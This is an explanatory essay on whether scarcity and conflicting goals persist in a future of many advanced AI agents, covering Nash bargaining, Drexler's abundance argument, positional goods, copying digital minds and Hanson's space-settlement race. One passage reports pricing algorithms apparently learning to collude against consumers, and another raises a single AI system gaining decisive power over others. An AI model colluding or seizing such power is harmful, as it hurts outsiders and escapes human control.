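# Scarcity and Conflicting Goals in a Future of Many Advanced AI Agents

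## What scarcity, conflicting goals and bargaining mean

A thing is scarce when there is less of it than all agents together would use if it were free. An agent is anything that has goals and can act on them: a person, a company, a state, or an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own. Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence ask whether scarcity, and the conflicts between goals that come with it, would still shape events after advanced AI had made the world many times richer. The question matters most for a future in which many independent agents hold power. If several agents want different things, we cannot predict from the world's total wealth who will get what, or whether they will settle it peacefully.

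The subject draws on economics, the study of war, and game theory, which is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of its central words, "scarcity" and "conflict", each cover quite different situations.

### Kinds of scarcity

Bread costs money in a rich country even though there is enough for everyone to eat. *Relative and absolute scarcity of nature* (Baumgärtner, Becker and colleagues, 2004) uses this example to explain relative scarcity. To get one more loaf, a buyer gives up something else of value, and bakers can make more bread by drawing flour, labour and electricity away from other uses. In a besieged town, no new flour comes in, and at some point a hungry person will not trade a slice of bread for any number of CDs or any amount of petrol. Scarcity is absolute when something that meets a basic need is running out and nothing can replace it.

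Daoud (2009), in *Robbins versus Malthus' view of scarcity*, objects to tying the distinction between absolute and relative scarcity to needs and wants. He defines absolute scarcity by comparing how much of any good a population requires with how much is available. Relative scarcity arises when one limited stock has to serve several competing ends. He illustrates relative scarcity with Robinson Crusoe, who would like 100 units of water: 1 to drink, 19 for the animals that feed him, 40 for washing, and 40 for his flowers and some animals he keeps for company. With only 60 units, Crusoe covers his drinking water and the animals that feed him, uses most of the rest for washing, and lets the flowers go nearly dry. If the island had water for thousands of people like him, he would have no reason to economise.

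The version based on needs is more useful for thinking about a very rich future. AI-driven growth might end hunger, and with it absolute scarcity of food, while agents kept competing for land or computing power. Whether they would keep competing is uncertain. The economist Lionel Robbins, whose 1932 definition of economics rests on scarce means with alternative uses, thought abundance was rare, if only because the day has twenty-four hours. Daoud (2010), in *Robbins and Malthus on Scarcity, Abundance, and Sufficiency*, responds that this view makes scarcity look natural and universal, and so overlooks the states in which people have enough.

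Scarcity also depends on the type of good. A good is rival when one agent's use of it leaves less for others, as with a loaf, a plot of land or an hour on a particular computer. A mathematical proof or the formula for a drug is non-rival because a million users can have it at once, and serving one more costs almost nothing. Once produced, a non-rival good need not be scarce unless an owner restricts access. A commons, such as an ocean fishery, is a rival good open to many users who are hard to exclude and whose use depletes or congests it.

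Positional goods are goods whose value depends on having more or better than others. Rank is the clearest example, and the best location is another. Even if output grows a thousandfold, there will still be only one first place. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* surveys hopes for the world after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work). It counts positional goods among the hard questions left open by talk of curing cancer and solving energy, because competition for them stays zero-sum even under abundance, meaning that whatever one side gains, another loses.

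### Opposed goals and fighting

Goals conflict when one agent's success reduces another's. They can conflict even when they sound identical. Two rivals for a single prize have conflicting goals, though both would describe their aim as "winning the prize", while two teammates who care only that their team wins share the same goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast and adds that an AI agent that faithfully serves its owner also takes on the owner's conflicts. If the owners' interests diverge, making every agent obedient does not prevent conflict among the agents.

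Some groups of AI agents share a single purpose, so their goals cannot clash in this way. For example, a planner, a programmer and a reviewer may have different tasks but work together to write the same software. By contrast, a trading agent that maximises its own profit may ignore or even undermine the aims of the market it trades in. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) treat such independent objectives as a defining property of a society of AI agents, and they expect conflicts of interest where the objectives clash over limited resources.

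Conflicting goals don't necessarily lead to a fight. A buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one, but they usually trade. Companies compete for the same customers within the law. Governments may threaten each other for decades without going to war. Fighting is also an option, but it is wasteful because neither side gets to keep what the fight destroys.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly, as one of three ways in which groups of AI agents fail:

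- Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. In one of their experiments, a driving model had learned the American rule of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another the Indian rule of pulling left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training.
- Conflict occurs when agents with partly opposed goals end up with an outcome that they could have improved for at least one of them at no cost to the rest. War and lawsuits count, and so does a fishery that collapses from overuse although nobody attacked anybody.
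- Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason not to want. After German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, which Hammond and colleagues read as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude.

They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which greater capability may make worse, because those problems come from what the agents want. Collusion also shows that a bargain can suit everyone who agrees to it and still be bad for people who had no part in it.

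### What one more unit is worth

Agents differ in how much they value additional resources. Most people have diminishing returns, or concave preferences, which means each further unit of resources matters less to them than the one before. A second house adds less to a person's life than the first did, and a tenth adds very little. An agent with linear preferences values each further unit as much as the one before. One example is an agent that wants as many flourishing lives as possible and could support twice as many with twice the energy.

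An agent with diminishing returns will accept a smaller guaranteed share to avoid a risky fight than an agent with linear preferences will. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed share of a resource or fight for all of it, with an even chance of getting everything or nothing. Ignoring losses from the fighting itself, the linear agent will accept no less than a guaranteed half. If the agent's satisfaction instead rises with the square root of its share, the gamble is worth 0.5 to it on average, the same as a guaranteed quarter (the square root of 0.25 is 0.5), so it will settle for any share above a quarter. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists diminishing returns as a key assumption behind the hope that abundance will make agents cooperate. There is much less reason for that hope if agents have linear preferences or an unlimited appetite for status.

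Linear agents can nevertheless have good reason to make a deal, as a small example makes clear.

### A bargain between two agents

Two agents, A and B, have 1 unit of a resource to divide, such as the output of a new energy source. Both have linear preferences. If they fail to agree, A gets 0.3, B gets 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 is wasted, perhaps because they fight over it. The amounts they get without an agreement, here 0.3 and 0.1, are called the disagreement point.

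Any division that gives A more than 0.3 and B more than 0.1 is better for both than no deal. These divisions make up the bargaining range, in which A's share lies between 0.3 and 0.9. Moving from no deal to a division in this range is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Changing from one full division to another is never a Pareto improvement, since raising A's share from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, takes 0.1 from B. Both agents therefore want a deal, but their interests conflict over which one.

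Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out which division two rational agents should expect. He set conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. The agents should not pass up an outcome that both prefer. If their situations are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the result, and neither should the scale on which each agent measures its satisfaction. Nash proved that the only rule meeting all these conditions is to choose the outcome that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point.

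Call A's share x. A then gains x − 0.3 over having no deal, and B, who receives 1 − x, gains 0.9 − x. The product to maximise is

(x − 0.3) × (0.9 − x),

which peaks halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, at x = 0.6. A receives 0.6 and B receives 0.4. Each has gained 0.3, for a product of 0.09. An even split would have meant gains of 0.2 and 0.4, and a product of only 0.08.

Nobody has fought, and yet A walks away with half as much again as B. The entire gap comes from what each could have had without a deal. For two linear agents dividing 1 unit, A's share is one half plus half the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, so anything that changes those payoffs changes the bargain:

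| A without a deal | B without a deal | A's share of the bargain | B's share of the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A does better by strengthening its own fallback or by damaging B's. Both agents therefore have a motive to arm, stockpile and threaten even if they expect to reach a deal. In the last row, both have strengthened their fallbacks by the same amount, so the division is the same as at the start, and they have lost the resources they used. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to bargaining with threats.

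The agents' preferences also affect the split. If both agents would get nothing without a deal and both have linear preferences, they divide the unit evenly. If B instead has the square-root preferences described above, its share drops to a third because it is easier to satisfy.

Nash makes the strong assumptions that both agents are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each knows exactly what the other wants. Real bargainers may not reach his solution, or any outcome in the bargaining range. One cause, which Hammond and colleagues count among the major sources of costly conflict, is a commitment problem. A deal that both sides want fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and cannot prove that it won't. For example, B might turn down 0.4 today if it expects A to be far stronger in ten years and to renegotiate then.

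Agents can find bargains more easily when they value different things. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack have no money, so they barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points by his own valuation and Jack gains 5 by his, although the trade creates no new goods.

Agents can also trade over moral convictions. A moral trade is an exchange between parties with different values that makes the world better by each party's standards. For example, one agent might care most about untouched wilderness and another about creating as many happy minds as possible. The agent that wants more minds could leave a region alone if the other stops objecting to building elsewhere.

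### One power or several

Bargaining requires that the other side can refuse. If A could simply take the whole unit at no cost, the disagreement point would be 1 for A and 0 for the other side, and there would be no bargaining range. An agent in that position has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to impose its will on all others. A world is unipolar if one power shapes the outcome and multipolar if several independent powers do.

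The debate about scarcity among many agents assumes a multipolar world, in which several independent agents survive the arrival of advanced AI. Researchers dispute that assumption because a single company, state or AI system might become powerful enough to dictate terms to the rest. Even the optimistic case for cooperation in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* requires that nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage before the means of large-scale bargaining are in place.

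Among those who grant the assumption, some hold that abundance removes most reasons to fight, because an agent that already has plenty gains little from a larger share and risks a lot by fighting for it. Others hold that scarcity returns at any level of wealth, since wants can grow along with means and some things, such as first place, can't be made more plentiful. A third view is that goals will still conflict, but capable agents will settle their differences by trading, much as Bill and Jack did. A fourth is that even very capable agents can fail to agree, and may end up in fights that every one of them would have given something up to avoid.

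## The view that abundance removes most reasons to fight

The hope that wealth will end the struggle for resources is much older than AI. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during a world depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher a century later. He reasoned that capital growing by 2 per cent a year would multiply seven and a half times in a hundred years, and that technical efficiency was rising as well. He concluded that by about 2030 humanity might have solved the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or be within sight of solving it. He thought three hours of work a day would then be enough for most people.

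Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only when meeting the need puts them above their neighbours. He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs and turn their energies to other things. But he allowed that relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth.

Keynes's forecast also assumes "no important wars and no important increase in population". He treated peace as one of the conditions for abundance and did not argue that abundance would bring peace, so anyone who expects wealth to stop fighting needs a separate argument.

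### Predictions that money will lose its importance

Technology leaders now forecast greater abundance than Keynes did, and sooner. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, talks of "radical abundance". Fortune (2026) reported that he expects a new golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years, with new materials that make fusion or better solar power possible. According to a profile in TIME, he also believes that conflicts over scarce resources will fade once AI has helped to make energy free and carbon-free.

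Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, goes further. In November 2025 he guessed that money would "stop being relevant" if AI and robotics kept improving (Fortune, 2025). The following month he said on a podcast that money is a "database for labor allocation", so nobody will need it once machines can satisfy all human needs (Fortune, 2025). At the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he predicted that robots would outnumber people, and that people would eventually be unable to think of anything more to ask them for. In June he argued that the output of goods and services will outgrow the supply of money, and that prices will fall until currency has no purpose (Rogelberg, 2026).

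Manufactured goods could well become very cheap, but that would not make money useless, since each dollar would buy more. Money would lose its purpose only if nothing were scarce. Musk himself told the Davos audience that electricity was the limit on AI and that manufacturers might soon make more chips than anyone could power.

Cheap production also does not determine who owns the machines. Rogelberg reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once supported a universal basic income and now prefers "collective ownership". The economist Ioana Marinescu told her that those who gain from AI may refuse to pay for everyone else. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh accepts that basic goods may become nearly free, but doubts that people will stop wanting more than their neighbours have.

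These forecasts come mostly from interviews and contain little reasoning about why rich and powerful agents would keep the peace. The engineer Eric Drexler has developed that reasoning in much more detail.

### Drexler's argument

Drexler presented the idea in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), and developed it in an article with the same title (2024). "Paretotopian" combines "Pareto" and "utopia", and describes a future in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost nobody is worse off. He thinks that if leaders expect a huge expansion, they will see less reason to fight over what exists now.

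He begins with an example in which two parties, A and B, each hold half of a fixed unit of resources. Whatever A gains, B loses, so their interests are directly opposed.

If the total now grows by 50 per cent, to 1.5, both A and B can gain, because any division that gives A between 0.5 and 1 leaves B with at least what it had. But the temptation to be greedy is still strong. If A takes 90 per cent, it has 1.35 and B has 0.15, less than a third of what B started with. Drexler points out that planners usually see 50 per cent growth as distant, which is one reason they think of resources as fixed.

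If the total grows to 1,000 and A takes 90 per cent, B still gets 100, which is 200 times its original holding. Nearly any division now leaves neither side worse off than it began, whereas at a total of 1.5 A's share had to lie in the middle third.

Drexler values resources on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. On this scale, a party that accepts half of the thousandfold total gains almost ten doublings, and taking 90 per cent instead would add less than one more.

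Trying to take 90 per cent is also dangerous, because other parties will resist, and a war could destroy the expansion along with much of what already exists. A party that aims for a division the others find reasonably fair is more likely to get their support. Drexler said in the talk that "greed brings risk" and concluded that trying to grab everything has a negative expected value once this risk is counted.

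His case is stronger because some wants can be fully satisfied, so additional resources lose value even faster than on the logarithmic scale. A growing part of what people value may also be information, which one side can use without leaving less for the other, so neither side gains by seizing the other's copy.

Drexler (2026) adds in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that nobody can be confident of winning a race for the most powerful AI. A rival may have made progress in secret, intelligence reports may be wrong, and no one knows how a conflict with advanced AI on both sides would go.

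### How much risk would an agent accept?

A small calculation makes it possible to test the argument. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it is not Drexler's own. Each side starts with 0.5, and the total grows to T. An agent can accept half of T. Or it can try for 90 per cent, with a probability p of failing and falling back to 0.5. If u(x) is the value the agent places on holding x, the highest risk of failure it will accept is

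p = [u(0.9T) − u(0.5T)] / [u(0.9T) − u(0.5)].

The fraction divides the extra value of winning 90 per cent, rather than accepting half, by the difference in value between winning and losing the gamble.

| Total after growth | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59% | 71% |
| 10 | 20% | 47% |
| 100 | 11% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 44% |
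| 1,000,000 | 4% | 44% |

The logarithmic agent gains the same amount from greed in every row. Raising its share from 50 per cent to 90 per cent adds the natural logarithm of 1.8, or about 0.59, whatever the total. Drexler concedes this in a footnote, where he notes that a logarithmic model values a doubling equally at any level of wealth. Abundance therefore works by raising the value of what the agent could lose, which is the half share it could have had safely. Compared with the original 0.5, half of the total is worth 0.41 when the total is 1.5, and 6.91 when it is 1,000.

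Drexler answers that logarithms are a poor guide to how people think about such large changes. Most people on $100,000 a year, he says, would be far keener to double that income than to turn a windfall of $100 million into $200 million. If he is right, people would accept less risk than the table suggests. For example, an agent whose satisfaction has a ceiling, with u(x) = 2 − 1/x, would refuse the gamble at a total of 1,000 if the risk of failure were even 0.1%.

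Abundance does far less to deter agents with linear preferences from fighting. For them, the prize grows as fast as the possible loss, so the risk they will accept levels off at four ninths, or about 44 per cent, however large the total grows. Such an agent would refuse a fight at even odds but accept one with a 60 per cent chance of winning. At a total of 1,000, the logarithmic agent would want a chance of about 92 per cent.

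The result also depends on how agents see the growth. Drexler's footnote specifies a single decision about one enormous expansion. If the growth instead came as ten doublings, and a logarithmic agent judged each one separately with its current holdings as the fallback, it would accept a risk of up to 46 per cent every time, however rich it had become. An agent that looks ahead would be more careful, since a fight today could deprive it of all the later doublings, but only if it believes they are coming. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists this belief among the assumptions of the optimistic view, and warns of a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives.

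The table also assumes that an agent whose grab fails keeps everything it already had. If failure instead destroys nine tenths of what it had, the logarithmic agent accepts a risk of only 18 per cent at a total of 1.5, down from 59. At 1,000 the figure falls from 8 per cent to 6. So the threat of a destructive war can deter such an agent even without much growth. The linear agent still accepts a risk of 44 per cent at 1,000.

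### Can the weaker side be safe?

A party with plenty may have no wish to attack anyone and still fear a richer neighbour. Abundance might even make this fear worse, since a thousandfold larger economy can build a thousandfold larger army. Drexler accepts that abundance changes what parties want without making them secure. He responds that defence can be stable even when one side has far more resources. The article on Paretotopian goal alignment states this conclusion but leaves the reasons for elsewhere.

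Drexler gives the reasons in two later essays, which start from the security dilemma, in which each side arms to protect itself but appears to threaten the other, setting off an arms race. Drexler draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most dangerous when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) expects AI to change both conditions. Automated industry could produce defensive systems quickly and in enormous numbers, and inspection systems could show that a rival was not preparing an attack without revealing its other secrets. If the parties agreed to build a great deal of defence and very little offence, defenders could be safe even where one attacking weapon would beat one defending weapon.

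Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, gives the example of an engineered pandemic. Even if nobody could stop one once it had begun, AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism.

The same essay puts rough numbers on the choice between great powers. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If one dominates, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both seek domination, either may win. A power would give up guaranteed cooperation for a gamble on domination only if its risk of losing were no more than 2.5 per cent.

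Cooperation isn't guaranteed. If B cooperates, A gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by dominating B. If B seeks domination, A does better in an uncertain contest than by being conquered. A therefore has a reason to seek domination whatever B does, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side follows its own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Drexler says that the two would cooperate if they had confidence in each other. Abundance can't provide that confidence, because it reduces the reward for betrayal to five points without removing it, so the confidence would have to come from defences that make betrayal fail.

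The claim about defence is therefore the weakest part of the case, since rivals would need to agree on inspections and mass deployment before the defences could make agreement safe. Drexler calls it a truism that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", but a weaker state facing a stronger one would find it hard to position them. He proposes that governments prepare plans now and adopt them when an arms race looks too dangerous. A state that sees the benefit first could press its rival to cooperate, mainly by warning it about shared risks. These are reasonable suggestions for how a deal might start, but they do not show that the defences would work, and Drexler himself says the subject needs more investigation. He also notes that if one power became confident of winning, its adversary might strike first.

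### Status, power and old grievances

Drexler concedes that wealth can soften competition for status only to some degree. In the future he pictured in 2018, billionaires build starships while the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. Everyone lives well, but the ranking is unchanged, so people who mind being at the bottom still have something to resent.

A desire for power over others is harder to satisfy than a desire for material goods, and Drexler says it "remains problematic". More wealth can give two people larger houses, but they cannot each have control over the other.

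Drexler also admits that his payoff of 100 for domination rests on material welfare and "may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary", or of taking back sacred national soil. If victory were worth 150 instead, with everything else unchanged, the risk of losing that a power would accept would rise from 2.5 per cent to 22 per cent. Drexler believes that competition for resources underlies much human conflict, but that religion, ethnicity and grievance have since become causes in their own right. Even if the competition vanished, he writes, its effects would persist indefinitely.

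## The view that scarcity returns however rich the future is

Drexler concedes that wealth does little to settle who ranks highest. People who expect scarcity to return think it will affect much more than rank, for four reasons: some goods exist in a fixed amount; physics limits the supply of everything else; the number of claimants may grow faster than wealth; and after a long competition, most resources may belong to agents who use everything they have to get more. These reasons support different conclusions. Everyone may still be fed in a world where the best address always costs a fortune, but perhaps not in one where minds copy themselves without limit.

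### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He compared competing for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. He expected people in rich countries to put more and more effort into this competition, and to find growth disappointing as a result.

Advanced AI may lead to new services that people value because a human provides them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed this in June 2026 with two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research institute Epoch. Imas calls these services the "relational sector". For example, patients might still pay extra for a person to deliver their diagnosis and support them, even if software took over all of a doctor's other tasks. The supply of such people grows only with the human population, and each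 has limited hours of attention to give.

Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. He and his collaborators told some bidders that a person had made it and others that an AI had. Bidders valued the human version much more highly when it was the only copy. They offered far less for it when told there were 500 copies, but the number of copies did not affect bids for the AI version. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. If so, the artist cannot escape scarcity by producing more, because each extra copy lowers the value of the others. We can infer little about doctors or tutors from one art print, though, and Imas says economists have almost no data on how much people would pay to keep a human in most jobs.

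Trammell doubts that human services will come to make up most of the economy. He imagines that a Mongolian of the distant past might have expected automation to give people all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted, leaving them to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though he says it could go either way.

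Much depends on how quickly people tire of machine-made goods, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose people now split their spending evenly between those goods and human services, and the supply of machine-made goods then grows a thousandfold while the supply of human services stays the same. Spending on machine-made goods is their quantity times their price, and the price rises or falls with how much people value one more unit.

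| Value of one more machine-made unit, at quantity x | Spending on machine-made goods, compared with human services | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√x | 32 times as much | 3% |
| 1/x (logarithmic preferences) | the same | 50% |
| 1/x² | a thousandth | 99.9% |

The last row describes an agent whose satisfaction has an upper limit. Such an agent has almost no reason to fight over manufactured wealth, but nearly all its spending would go to things that growth cannot make more plentiful, so satiation shifts competition to those things instead of ending it.

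Competition of this kind need not be harmful. If people bid up the price of human company, the money goes to other people, who may have no other work to sell. Competition for rank is harsher, because nobody can supply more rank at any price. Fixed supply is a good reason to expect lasting rivalry and some very high prices, but it doesn't imply that people will go hungry.

### Chips, energy and the reachable universe

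Computing power shows how abundance and scarcity can grow together. Under Moore's law, the price of computing roughly halves every 18 months. In Trammell's "pessimistic" version, the value of computation also halves every 18 months, because people run out of uses for it. Patel cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing had been falling even as the number of transistors grew rapidly.

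AI may have reversed this. According to Patel, an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia announced in 2022, cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out and the world had far more computing power. He explains that smarter models make each hour on a chip more valuable. Adding computing power also depends on a few suppliers, including Korean makers of high-bandwidth memory, chip factories in Taiwan and the Dutch company ASML. Musk expects electricity to be the tighter limit.

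These shortages show that demand can outrun even very fast growth in supply, but not that it always will. Companies can build more factories and power stations, so a permanent limit has to come from physics.

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and the Sun gives off nearly 4 × 10²⁶. Energy use could therefore double 44 times before it matched the Sun's output, while Drexler's thousandfold expansion needs only ten doublings. At 3 per cent growth a year, 44 doublings would take about a thousand years. After that, growth in energy use would require other stars.

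The supply of stars is also finite. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) distinguishes the observable universe from the smaller "affectable" universe, the part we could still influence. The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars, but 95 per cent of the galaxies we can now observe lie outside it. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a ship or signal leaving today would never reach those galaxies. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that such a boundary, called an event horizon, exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates.

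If ten billion people shared the affectable universe equally, each would get two galaxies, or about 100 billion stars. Someone who wants only a long and comfortable life could never use that much, so stars would not be scarce if everyone were like this. But they would be scarce for an agent with linear preferences that wants as many flourishing lives as possible. A finite universe therefore guarantees scarcity only if some agents have wants on that scale.

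The number of galaxies we can reach is shrinking, but too slowly to give anyone much reason to hurry. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, estimates that we lose about one part in five billion each year. If we waited a thousand years, we would lose about one part in five million of what we could ever have reached. If there is a rush to the stars, fear of rivals is more likely to cause it than the loss of galaxies.

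### When the claimants multiply

The share of 100 billion stars per person assumes that the population stays at ten billion. If it doubled 37 times, each person would have less than one star, even if everyone could reach their stars immediately. Those doublings would take about 2,500 years at 1 per cent growth a year, or 37 years at one doubling a year.

A population of digital minds might double every year, which a human population cannot do. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that anyone with enough hardware can copy a digital mind quickly and exactly. Population changes that take humans centuries could then happen within one lifetime.

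The problem is worse because settlers cannot reach all their stars at once. Suppose a civilisation expands in every direction at a constant speed through evenly spaced stars. The number of stars it holds grows with the cube of time, so it holds a thousand times as many in year 10,000 as in year 1,000. Over the same 9,000 years, a population growing by 1 per cent a year multiplies by 1.01⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁹.

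| Yearly population growth | Population in year 10,000, compared with year 1,000 | Resources per head, compared with year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.5 times | 400 times |
| 0.1% | 8,000 times | one eighth |
| 1% | about 10³⁹ times | about 10⁻³⁶ |

Faster ships do not change this result much. In year t, the volume grows at a yearly rate of 3/t whatever the speed, which is 0.3 per cent in year 1,000 and 0.03 per cent in year 10,000. Any population that keeps growing at a steady rate will therefore eventually outgrow its territory.

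No population could reach the bottom row, because minds need energy to run. Growth would have to stop long before that, either because agents chose to stop making copies or because new copies could no longer pay for their upkeep. The economist Robin Hanson expects the second outcome in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of emulated human brains. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, someone has a reason to make another. Competition among the copies then drives wages down towards the cost of running them. Hanson doesn't think their lives need be miserable, but most of them would have little to spare, even though the economy as a whole would be enormously rich.

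The economist Thomas Malthus made this argument about people and food in 1798. History since then counts against a simple version of it, because fertility has fallen in almost every country that has grown rich. Digital minds might also choose to make few copies of themselves, or agree on a limit.

An agreement to limit population would have to bind even very small groups. Suppose one mind in a million ignores the limit and the number of its descendants grows by 1 per cent a year, while the rest of the population stays constant. The defectors would equal the rest in number after about 1,400 years, or after about 20 years if they doubled every year.

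They would also need hardware and energy, however, and could get enough only if the others sold it to them or failed to protect it. Secure ownership would confine the poverty to the families that chose to copy themselves, though a rule granting every copy an equal share would undo that protection. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that the mix of behaviour in the future depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but there is little coordination on a larger scale. The Malthusian argument shows that wealth alone cannot secure a high standard of living for ever, but not that the agents will fail to limit their numbers.

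### Burning the cosmic commons

An unclaimed star system is a commons, because anyone who can get there may take it. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modeled how settlers would behave if nobody could enforce ownership of empty systems and the first to land kept them. He wanted to know which kinds of settlers would be at the frontier after a very long time.

In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered "oases" such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and starts a colony, whose resources R increase the longer it stays. The colony then launches new seeds at a cost of C each. Dust and cosmic rays destroy many of them, so that on average A seeds have to leave for one to survive the flight. Leaving aside the fixed cost of the launch equipment, the number of seeds that survive the trip is

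G = R / (C × A).

Settlers can give up some offspring to spread faster. A colony that launches sooner has fewer resources and can launch fewer seeds, but its descendants move on earlier. Faster seeds take more resources to make, and seeds that fly farther before landing are more likely to die on the way.

If colonies at the frontier are multiplying, with G above 1, some of their descendants could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, have fewer offspring, and still not die out. These descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This can repeat as long as there are spare offspring to give up, so the frontier settles down only when G has fallen to 1, meaning that on average just one of the seeds a frontier colony launches survives to found a new colony.

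For example, take stars 10 light years apart and seeds that fly at half the speed of light, of which 1 in 100 survives. One lineage waits 100 years at each star and launches 1,000 seeds. Ten survive, and the lineage advances 10 light years every 120 years. A hastier lineage waits 50 years and launches 100 seeds. Only one survives, but this lineage advances 10 light years every 70 years. After 10,000 years it is some 600 light years ahead, and it has had first choice of everything on the way. (These numbers are invented, and Hanson's settlers choose among many more options.)

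The competition leads settlers to use resources lavishly on better seeds. Hanson calculates that if the danger per light year is constant, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth the same as a million seeds that are twice as good at surviving impacts. A colony would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into each of the tougher seeds.

Colonies that fall behind the frontier multiply, but if they keep their ancestors' preferences, they go on chasing it instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns up the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. A project to capture most of a star's light might take too long to benefit the settlers, so they would leave that light unused. His model therefore implies that settlers would waste some resources and neglect others.

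Hanson used this to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien engineering. One survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that local matter intercepts less than 1 per cent of each star's light. This fits his model, but Hanson accepts that it would be equally unsurprising if almost no star system ever produced interstellar settlers, so the finding doesn't show whether the model is right.

Some astronomers thought selection would work in the opposite direction. Hanson quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their own weapons, so the ones that last long enough to settle the galaxy are the least likely to conquer it. This would stop the race only if almost every aggressive group destroyed itself before leaving home, since even one that escaped could set the pace.

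### Can settlers avoid the waste?

The simplest remedy is to agree on who owns which stars before anyone leaves, but enforcing the agreement is harder. In a March 1998 email discussion of the model with Wei Dai, Hanson explained that a race without property rights already runs at the fastest speed settlers can sustain, so ownership rules could only slow it down. Anyone who cheated would get ahead of the law-abiding settlers, and the resources needed to catch the cheat would grow roughly exponentially with the lead. Dai replied that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area, because police who set out after the offence would probably arrive too late.

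Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so competition has many generations to shape them. Settlers who sent probes over very long distances would go through few generations. The model also requires values to vary or mutate. Living things cannot avoid mutation, but a digital probe can carry several copies of its instructions, compare them, and correct errors. The first settlers might therefore be able to determine the goals of their descendants billions of years later.

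Agents could also race first and enjoy the results afterwards. A probe that will one day build happy communities needs nearly the same engines, shielding and factories as a probe that only spreads, plus a few more instructions that add almost no weight.

Suppose two powers start expanding at the same time from points 10 light years apart, each at a steady speed, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If one is slower by a small fraction e, it gets a sphere with a radius of about 10/(2e) light years before the other surrounds it.

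| How much slower | Radius of the region that the slower power reaches first |
|---|---|
| 1 part in 100 | 500 light years |
| 1 part in a million | 5 million light years |
| 1 part in a billion | 5 billion light years |
| 1 part in a trillion | 5 trillion light years |

The reachable universe is finite, with a radius of roughly 16 billion light years, so agents with enormous wants are certain to face scarcity. The same limit means that a power that expanded one part in a trillion slower than its rival would reach the edge long before the rival could surround it, and would get almost half of everything.

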